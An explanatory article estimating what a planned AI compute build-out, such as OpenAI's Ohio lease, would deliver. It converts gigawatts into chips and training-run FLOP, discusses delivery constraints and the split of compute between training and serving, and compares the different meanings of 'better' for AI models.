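# Do more GPUs make proportionally better AI models? How to judge what a planned compute build-out will deliver

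## The question and the units it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models grow largely by adding compute, the amount of calculation their chips can perform. They usually describe new capacity by the electrical power it will draw, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a 20-year lease on about 8 GW of capacity in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). The first 0.8 GW should become available in 2028, and construction will run through 2032. OpenAI wrote that it needs the capacity to train new models and meet growing demand for its products.

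Readers of news about a planned compute build-out learn how much electricity the chips will use, but they may also want to know how much better the models will become. Whether five times as many chips will produce models five times as good depends partly on how the developer uses the chips and how much computation a gigawatt can power, and even more on what "better" means.

### What AI chips do

A modern language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. To turn a piece of text into a prediction, a computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. Each multiplication is simple, but there are a great many. Most do not depend on one another, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do thousands at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but this ability has made them the standard chip for AI.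 Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of data. After each prediction, the training software compares the model's guess with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

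Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and a person or a program scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. It happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a hard question can take far more calculation than an easy one.

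Developers use the same kinds of chips for all of this work and for the many smaller experiments they run to decide how to train the next model. A company could therefore double its number of chips without changing its models, if it used every new chip to serve more customers.

### Counting calculation

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A job's size is the total FLOP it requires, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years for a job of GPT-4's size, and 100,000 of them would need a little over a day.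 Real jobs take several times longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed and much training uses more precise numbers, which chips process more slowly.

Since most fleets mix several kinds of chip, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that the conversion divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit covers only rated arithmetic speed, not memory or networking, which also affect how fast a real job runs.

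Turning gigawatts into H100e takes one more number, the power that each chip needs once it sits in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,453 watts for an H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. For one gigawatt of H100s, the sum is:

- 1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,453 W per chip ≈ 688,000 chips
- 688,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.36 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

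The amount of compute a gigawatt can power depends on the chip. The newer Nvidia GB200 needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so one gigawatt can power about 478,000 of them, equivalent to 1.21 million H100e. That is 1.76 times as much compute as H100s would provide with the same electricity.

Gigawatt figures don't always measure the same electricity, either. The headline of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10 GW for the Ohio site, which matches the new energy infrastructure planned there. OpenAI's figure of 8 GW covers only the computing equipment. Anyone comparing two announcements needs to check what each figure covers.

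### Four meanings of "better"

**Loss** is a model's average error when it predicts text. It is usually defined as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Loss is useful for planning because developers can measure it precisely and it falls smoothly as compute grows. But customers don't pay for lower loss itself, and the number alone gives little idea of what a model can do.

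**Higher benchmark scores.** A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Most scores are percentages, so a model that gets 60% cannot double its score. To avoid this limit, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and the index gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. As the index rises, scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve. They barely change while the test is too hard, climb quickly in the middle and flatten near the top.

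**Longer tasks.** *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task the agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the working time a human expert needs. METR estimates this time for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the agent on each task six times, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

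The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The tasks are more self-contained than most jobs, have clearer success criteria, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour day of office work. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which limits how well the measure can track the strongest models.

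**More economic value** is closest to what customers and investors care about, but different ways of measuring it give very different answers. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 models. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in the time people took. The quality of their finished work did not improve with stronger models, even though the output of the models working alone did. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work was good enough. Participants had only a standard chat window with limited tools, so the experiment may understate what current models can add.

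The close match between OpenAI's revenue growth and its compute growth is good evidence that the company could sell what its chips produced, but weak evidence that compute made each model proportionally better. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that annualised revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while compute, measured in gigawatts, grew 9.5 times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the compute growth at roughly 17 times when measured in H100e. Revenue also rises when a company serves more people with the same model, and higher revenue pays for more chips. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar later proposed measuring the cost of a successful outcome instead, including the time, retries, oversight and errors along the way.

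### How the measure changes the answer

Most claims about the returns to compute fit one of three simple formulas. Let *C* be compute and *y* be the chosen measure of "better".

- Proportional growth: *y* = *kC*. Ten times the compute gives ten times the result.
- Logarithmic growth: *y* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, *b*.
- Power-law growth: *y* = *kC*ᵖ. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the result by the same factor, 10ᵖ. When *p* lies between 0 and 1, returns diminish.

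The table applies the formulas to the same increases in compute. The logarithmic column is an invented index that starts at 100 and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase.

| Compute | Proportional | Logarithmic index | Power law, *p* = 1/2 | Power law, *p* = 1/20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 3.2 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 10 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 130 | 32 | 1.41 |

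A thousand times the compute can thus mean a thousandfold gain or a gain of 41%, depending on the exponent. Forethought derives the smallest exponent, 1/20, from a 2020 OpenAI study, with accuracy defined as one divided by loss.

Phrases like "10% better" or "five times better" make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as hours or dollars. The capability index in the logarithmic column has no true zero. It could just as well have started at 0 or 1,000, so a rise from 100 to 110 is not a 10% improvement.

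Even the shape of progress can depend on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, argues that the roughly straight line of the ECI over time and the exponential curve of time horizons are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. For example, if every 10 points on an index corresponded to a threefold increase in time horizon, a 30-point gain would correspond to a 27-fold increase in task length for the same models.

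In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat the time horizon as a power law of training compute. They tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. The points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. They call this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

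Slow growth on one measure can also go with fast growth on another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute and value grows exponentially with intelligence, value is a power of compute, and with the right constants it is exactly proportional to compute. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, it eventually grows faster than compute. But Altman offered no measurement of value, and Merali's experiment found far smaller gains, at least for people using a chat window. Forethought says more cautiously that quality scores rise very slowly with resources, while real-world effects may scale much better.

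### A worked example: from 1.9 to 10 gigawatts

Consider a developer that grows from 1.9 GW of AI chips, which OpenAI had at the end of 2025, to 10 GW. OpenAI's existing fleet and the Ohio site would together come to about 10 GW. The company had also set a goal of 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI says it has already reached that goal, though its count includes recently signed contracts.

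If the developer goes from 1.9 GW to 10 GW with the same mix of chips, it would have about 5.3 times the compute (10 ÷ 1.9). Epoch AI estimates the 1.9 GW fleet at about 1.74 million H100e, so 10 GW would hold about 9.2 million. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, the developer would have about ten times the compute (9.5 times if it keeps the old chips in service, 10.5 times if it replaces them). A doubling is a reasonable assumption, since work per watt rose by a factor of 1.76 from the H100 to the GB200.

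Whether 10 GW is "enough" can mean two things: enough to train a much better model, or enough to serve everyone who wants to use it. An estimate that covers both goes through these steps:

1. Work out how many of the announced gigawatts will power running chips, and when.
2. Find the share of that compute that goes into training a model.
3. Estimate how much the extra training compute lowers the model's loss.
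4. Translate the lower loss into benchmark scores and longer tasks.
5. Add the effects of reinforcement learning and of longer thinking at the time of use.
6. Separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods and data.
7. Check the estimate against earlier jumps in compute.
8. Look for a point at which more compute stops helping.
9. Count what the chips can do after training, both for users and in the developer's own research.

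## Turning announced gigawatts into running chips

In three weeks of autumn 2025, OpenAI announced agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for chips that will draw a total of 26 GW. At the end of that year the company was running 1.9 GW, about 7% as much. None of the chips were due before the second half of 2026, so the gap doesn't mean anything had gone wrong. But an announced total can be far larger than the compute a developer can use in a given year.

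### What the companies agreed

The Nvidia agreement was a letter of intent, which normally leaves both companies free to withdraw. OpenAI (2025) described a plan to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, starting with Vera Rubin chips in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt started up. By early 2026, the planned investment had shrunk to a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In June, Tech Times expected Vera Rubin chips to ship to OpenAI that autumn.

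AMD's deal is firmer. OpenAI (2025) called it a definitive agreement, meaning a signed contract, for 6 GW over several generations of chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. The warrant takes effect in stages, the first with the first gigawatt and the later ones depending on further purchases, AMD's share price and OpenAI's progress. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to take delivery, but the companies announced no date for the sixth gigawatt.

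A year later, some of these chips were running. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported that OpenAI was among the first customers to bring AMD's Helios racks online. A rack is a cabinet of chips wired together to work as one system. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts (MW) of AMD capacity, starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028. This capacity is less than 8% of the existing 6 GW and is already included in it, so adding it to the total would count it twice. AMD plans roughly 3 GW across all its customers for 2027, so OpenAI will probably wait until 2028 or later for most of its 6 GW.

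Broadcom's 10 GW began as a term sheet, an outline of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract. OpenAI (2025) said Broadcom would start installing racks of OpenAI-designed chips in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's own chips are mainly for inference, so most of this capacity would run finished models rather than train new ones. The companies unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. ANI reported in *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) that deployment would start by the end of the year.

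Companies usually announce data center sites separately from the chip deals that will fill them. OpenAI's Ohio lease is for about 8 GW, but Nvidia has so far committed its financial backing only to a first phase of 4.25 GW. It has an option to back another 3.8 GW, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*. OpenAI will run only Nvidia systems there, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. The Ohio chips may therefore also count towards the 10 GW in Nvidia's letter of intent, so adding the two figures to get 18 GW could overstate the total by 8 GW.

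The result of the worked example depends heavily on the terms and dates. The developer's power grows 5.3-fold only if it gets the whole Ohio site. If only the first phase is built, the developer ends with about 6.2 GW, or 3.2 times its starting power. When the first 0.8 GW opens in 2028, it would have 2.7 GW, or 1.4 times its starting power.

### Power at the site and power at the chips

A data centre also uses electricity for cooling, and loses some in transformers and cables. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power the whole site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment (the IT power). Epoch AI uses a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.7 to allow for the possibility that OpenAI's figures cover whole sites.

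An H100, for example, accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power draw. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, bringing the total to the 1,453 watts used earlier to convert gigawatts into chips. At a PUE of 1.25, the site would have to supply about 1,820 watts per H100.

The Ohio site's figure for energy infrastructure, 10 GW, is 1.25 times its figure for computing equipment, 8 GW. That ratio isn't strictly a PUE, because a site can have more generating capacity than it uses, but it shows roughly how much the choice of figure matters.

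It is also unclear whether the announced power covers the whole site or only the computing equipment at Abilene, Texas, part of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI and its partners. In a 2025 essay on the pace of scaling, Epoch AI wrote that Crusoe, the campus's developer, aimed to expand it to 1.2 GW by 2026, two years after construction began. If all 1.2 GW went to the computing equipment, it could run GB200 chips equivalent to about 1.45 million H100e. If the 1.2 GW had to power the whole site, at a PUE of 1.3, the computing equipment would get 0.92 GW, enough for about 1.12 million H100e.

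### How much compute a gigawatt holds

OpenAI has disclosed its total power for three year-ends. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of about three months between sale and use. The last column divides Epoch's estimate by the disclosed power.

| End of year | Power | Estimated capacity | H100e per GW |
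|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917,000 |

Over two years, OpenAI's compute per gigawatt rose by 78% because the company kept adding newer chips to its older ones. It rose faster in the new capacity than across the whole fleet. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100e, or 1.04 million per gigawatt. That is between the figures for H100s (688,000) and GB200s (1.21 million), which makes sense because Nvidia's customers were moving from one to the other that year.

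These estimates could be well off. Epoch gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for the end of 2025, partly because OpenAI may have meant power at the site. Epoch considers this unlikely because the implied fleet of just over 1 million H100e looks too small. A separate estimate, based on what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the main estimate. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the main estimate. If that figure is right, OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in 2025 rather than quadrupled.

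What the worked example delivers depends on the chips that fill the new space. Here the developer keeps its 1.74 million H100e and adds 8.1 GW:

| Chips in the added 8.1 GW | H100e per GW | Total H100e | Growth in compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same mix as the whole 2025 fleet | 0.92 million | 9.2 million | 5.3 times |
| Same mix as the 2025 additions | 1.04 million | 10.2 million | 5.9 times |
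| GB200s only | 1.21 million | 11.5 million | 6.6 times |
| Twice the fleet's work per watt | 1.83 million | 16.6 million | 9.5 times |
| Same rate as the New Mexico plan | 2.08 million | 18.6 million | 10.7 times |

The last row comes from a Stargate site under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* entry projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028, and the developers plan 2.45 GW of power. That is 2.08 million H100e per gigawatt, or more if some of the power goes to cooling. It is therefore fair to assume that work per watt will double for chips that arrive around 2028. A developer limited to 2025's chips would get about six times the compute.

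This estimate would be too high if the 10 GW covered the whole site rather than just the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, the equipment would get 8 GW, and growth would fall from 9.5 times to 7.4 times.

### What delays delivery

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because the company did not have enough finished buildings with power. Such chips count as sales for Nvidia but add no usable compute.

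Connecting a very large site to the electricity grid can take years, so many developers build gas plants beside their data centres. These plants can be delayed too. In November 2026, Texas resumed approving permits for them after a two-month pause. Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter* that one permit covers 620 gas engines, with a combined capacity of 2.6 GW, which will supply a Stargate campus in Shackelford County. The previous permit allowed only 0.7 GW, less than half of what the campus needs, and construction was already well under way. Without the new permit, OpenAI could have had finished buildings without enough electricity to run them.

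A site with a permit may still lack fuel. The New Mexico site is meant to run on fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), says problems with the gas supply could delay the site by a year or two. That would push some of the most efficient capacity in OpenAI's plans towards 2030.

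Even a signed power contract can come with limits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) describes Project Camellia, a Georgia site where the plan is to buy 3.2 GW from the local utility in phases between 2028 and 2032. The utility may cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand on the grid is high. During a full 1 GW cut, the site would have to use other power or switch off almost a third of its load.

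Local opposition became a bigger risk in November 2026. In the US midterm elections, candidates who wanted to halt or restrict new data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, all states where OpenAI has large projects. The next governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had said during the campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards. After the elections, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise the capacity they expected for 2027, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Radar Digital. They had not announced any cut or delay. OpenAI responded by promising to consult residents, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*. It also offered to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of future campuses that it owns and operates.

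The chips can be late too. An AI processor needs fast memory beside it, and joining the two requires a specialised step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity delays the finished product, however many processors the factory makes. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 that AMD was working with suppliers to secure enough of both, along with wafers and other parts. Su was confident about 2027, and said AMD and its customers already knew which data centres would receive the GPUs. But AI developers were buying in a tight market, where memory had become expensive enough to hurt sales of personal computers.

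### Who pays, and how much

OpenAI will pay for the Ohio site only as finished capacity becomes available. Until then, other companies carry much of the risk. SB Energy, the SoftBank company building the campus, has to fund the construction, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of the site's value. The most Nvidia could owe is $105 billion, and it may never have to pay, although Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes the guarantee as an agreement to spend up to that amount. Deutscher reports that Nvidia would make up the difference in value if OpenAI gave up the lease, no other tenant came forward and SB Energy had to sell.

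Such guarantees help get a site built before its tenant can afford it, but they also expose several companies to the same risk. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, Nvidia could both lose a customer and owe money on the building.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 1.1 GW over the year, at a cost of roughly $14.5 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 10 GW would cost about $145 billion a year. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be higher because newer chips deliver more compute per gigawatt, and sellers can charge more for that.

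As of late 2026, money was not yet the main limit on OpenAI's or Anthropic's growth in compute. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute commitments for that year at about $50 billion, three times what it spent in 2025. At the 2025 price per gigawatt, this would pay for an average of about 3.5 GW over the year, roughly what OpenAI would need if its power tripled again to about 5.7 GW by year's end. Anthropic's spending was growing even faster, roughly quadrupling each year. Summaries on Epoch AI's page of Josh You's research put it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Neither company can triple its spending for many more years without extraordinary growth in revenue.

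### Why larger build-outs take longer

Epoch AI argued in its 2025 essay that growth in compute would soon slow, even if investors remained willing to pay. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors prefer to increase spending in steps and look at the results before taking the next one. Each step also takes longer than the last, because a larger project runs into slower kinds of construction:

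| What the developer has to do | Scale of investment | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

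From these figures, Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to build and completion. Its main example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was growing it 2.2-fold each year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

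Epoch gets a five-year delay because the waits accumulate. Investors hold back each round of spending until they have seen the results of the previous one, and those results take longer and longer to arrive. Adding just one year per tenfold increase in spending would delay the date by less than two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, less than two tenfold increases.

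This argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait. OpenAI agreed to 26 GW of chips before the first gigawatt was running, and its spending has since grown faster than the 2.2 times a year in Epoch's example. Construction can also go faster than the table shows. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. In 2025, Epoch believed Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer in existence, at about 300 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry, its successor held about 1.5 million H100e by November 2026, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

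The lead times look about right, though. The Ohio site should open about two years after OpenAI signed the lease and take about six years to finish. Epoch may therefore have predicted the slowdown too early but still be right that it will come.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

A developer can grow faster than the chip industry only by taking a larger share of the industry's output. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. OpenAI's fleet grew faster, about four times a year in 2024 and 2025.

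OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total grows. Together they used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined fleet quadruples every year while the world's total grows by a factor of 2.5, their share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 25% to 40%, then 64%, then just over 100%. Well before then, they would have to outbid nearly every other buyer, including the big cloud companies, five of which held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

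One developer's 10 GW is within reach, however. The worked example needs between 7.4 million additional H100e, if the new chips match the old fleet's work per watt, and 14.9 million, if they double it. Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. But supply has grown quickly since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

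It is harder to predict when the chips will be running. If OpenAI's power kept tripling every year, it would pass 10 GW in the middle of 2027. If the developer in the example reaches 10 GW at the end of 2029, with chips that do twice the work per watt, its compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. If it takes until the end of 2032, when construction in Ohio should finish, that factor falls to about 1.4. The same build-out could therefore continue the recent pace of growth or slow it sharply.

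## Finding the share of compute that trains a model

A developer uses some of its running chips to serve users, some for research experiments, and some for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. In 2024, final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. An estimate of the next model's quality therefore depends on a small part of the fleet, which can grow faster or slower than the whole.

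### Where the compute goes

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of that, $1.8 billion went to serving users and about $5 billion went to research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and training. These figures come from documents investors received in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of its final runs, so Epoch estimated it. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch multiplied the number of H100s (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price per chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). This gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme. For the other models, Epoch estimated the FLOP, then worked out the cost from that. All the final runs came to about $500 million, or a tenth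 of R&D spending.

The rest of the R&D budget pays for trying out ideas on smaller models, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Final runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

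A company behind the leaders may need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to tell. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share would also fall to about 12%.

A final run's share of spending understates its share of calculation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job. Suppose the final run uses its chips at 40% of their rated speed and the rest of R&D uses them at 20%. If the final run takes 10% of the money, it would do about 18% of the calculation.

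In more recent figures, the split between research and serving varies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving that year, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Anthropic's prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published in October 2026, showed that most of its compute spending in the first half of that year went to R&D. An estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, as reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

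| Developer and period | Compute spending | R&D | Serving users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | under a third |

### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

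training FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

For the worked example, assume that the developer gives a quarter of its fleet to the final run for 100 days, at 40% utilisation. The rated speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, which is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 1.9 GW, a quarter of the fleet is about 435,000 H100e, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

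- 435,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At 10 GW with the same mix of chips, a quarter of the fleet is about 2.3 million H100e:

- 2,300,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The first run would be about 75 times the size of GPT-4's, and the second nearly 400 times.

A quarter of the fleet for 100 days is close to what OpenAI used in 2024. Its fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100e that year, so it probably had around 200,000 in the summer, when it was training GPT-4.5. A training cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been between a fifth and a half of that fleet. A quarter of the chips for 100 days is also 6.8% of a year's chip time, close to the roughly 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that went to final training runs in 2024.

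These are the runs a developer could do, but it may choose smaller ones. At $2 per chip-hour, the run at 1.9 GW would cost about $2.1 billion, roughly four times Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. The run at 10 GW would cost about $11 billion at the same price.

It would also need 2.3 million H100e that could work together on one job. That is more than the Abilene campus can hold at 1.2 GW with GB200s, but less than half of what Epoch projects for the New Mexico site. A developer with 10 GW spread across many smaller sites would have to link several of them or do a smaller run.

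### How the assumptions change the result

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were. The results are in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Assumption changed | At 1.9 GW | At 10 GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| A tenth of the fleet | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Half of the fleet | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| 165 days | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| 20% utilisation | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Half the chip time on RL, at 10% utilisation | 0.9 | 4.9 |
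| Training with 8-bit numbers | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| Twice the fleet's work per watt in the added 8.1 GW | – | 14.2 |

The share of the fleet used for training is the hardest number to estimate, because a developer can change it from month to month. The length of the training run probably varies less. A longer run provides more FLOP, but better chips and methods may overtake it before it finishes.

Forty per cent utilisation is fairly optimistic. In their study of the Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, partly because those companies use H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. During RL a model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. The same chips may therefore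 deliver fewer FLOP as developers put more of the final run into RL.

Training with 8-bit numbers could double the result, since an H100 processes them twice as fast. But less precise numbers introduce rounding errors, which can spoil a training run if the developer doesn't control them. In Denain and Wu's sample, only MiniMax-M2 came from a developer that said it had trained in an 8-bit format. The real gain is also likely to be less than double, because faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the memory or the network.

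Errors in these assumptions multiply. If the developer used a tenth of its 10 GW fleet for the run and reached only 20% utilisation, it would get about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, barely more than the original estimate for 1.9 GW. The ratio between the two fleets is more reliable than either total, but only if the developer runs both in the same way, which it may not.

### Why five times the fleet need not mean five times the run

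Training compute grows by the same factor as the fleet only if the final run's share, length and utilisation stay the same. If the fleet grows 5.3-fold but the run's share falls from 25% to 12.5%, the run's compute grows 2.6-fold. If the share instead rises to 40%, it grows 8.4-fold. If the share falls below about 5%, the run uses less compute than before.

Serving users of popular products can take up chips that would otherwise train models. OpenAI's total spending on compute grew 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, but its R&D spending grew only about 1.6- to 1.8-fold, because serving users took a larger part of the budget. Some new capacity may never be available for training. For example, the chips OpenAI is designing with Broadcom are mainly for inference.

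Anthropic's share moved the other way, even though its business was growing faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that its revenue went from $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers fell from 40% to less than a third. Each dollar spent on serving brought in more than five dollars of revenue, up from less than two. The two spending shares come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same costs, but the change is large. A developer that earns more from each chip it uses for customers can pay for more research chips.

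The balance may have shifted again soon afterwards. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That included $5.0 billion for short-term compute, which the company says it buys when demand is high. If much of this compute was used to serve customers, their share probably rose. Short-term compute also costs significantly more than the same capacity on a long contract, so Anthropic's spending grew faster than the number of chips it could use.

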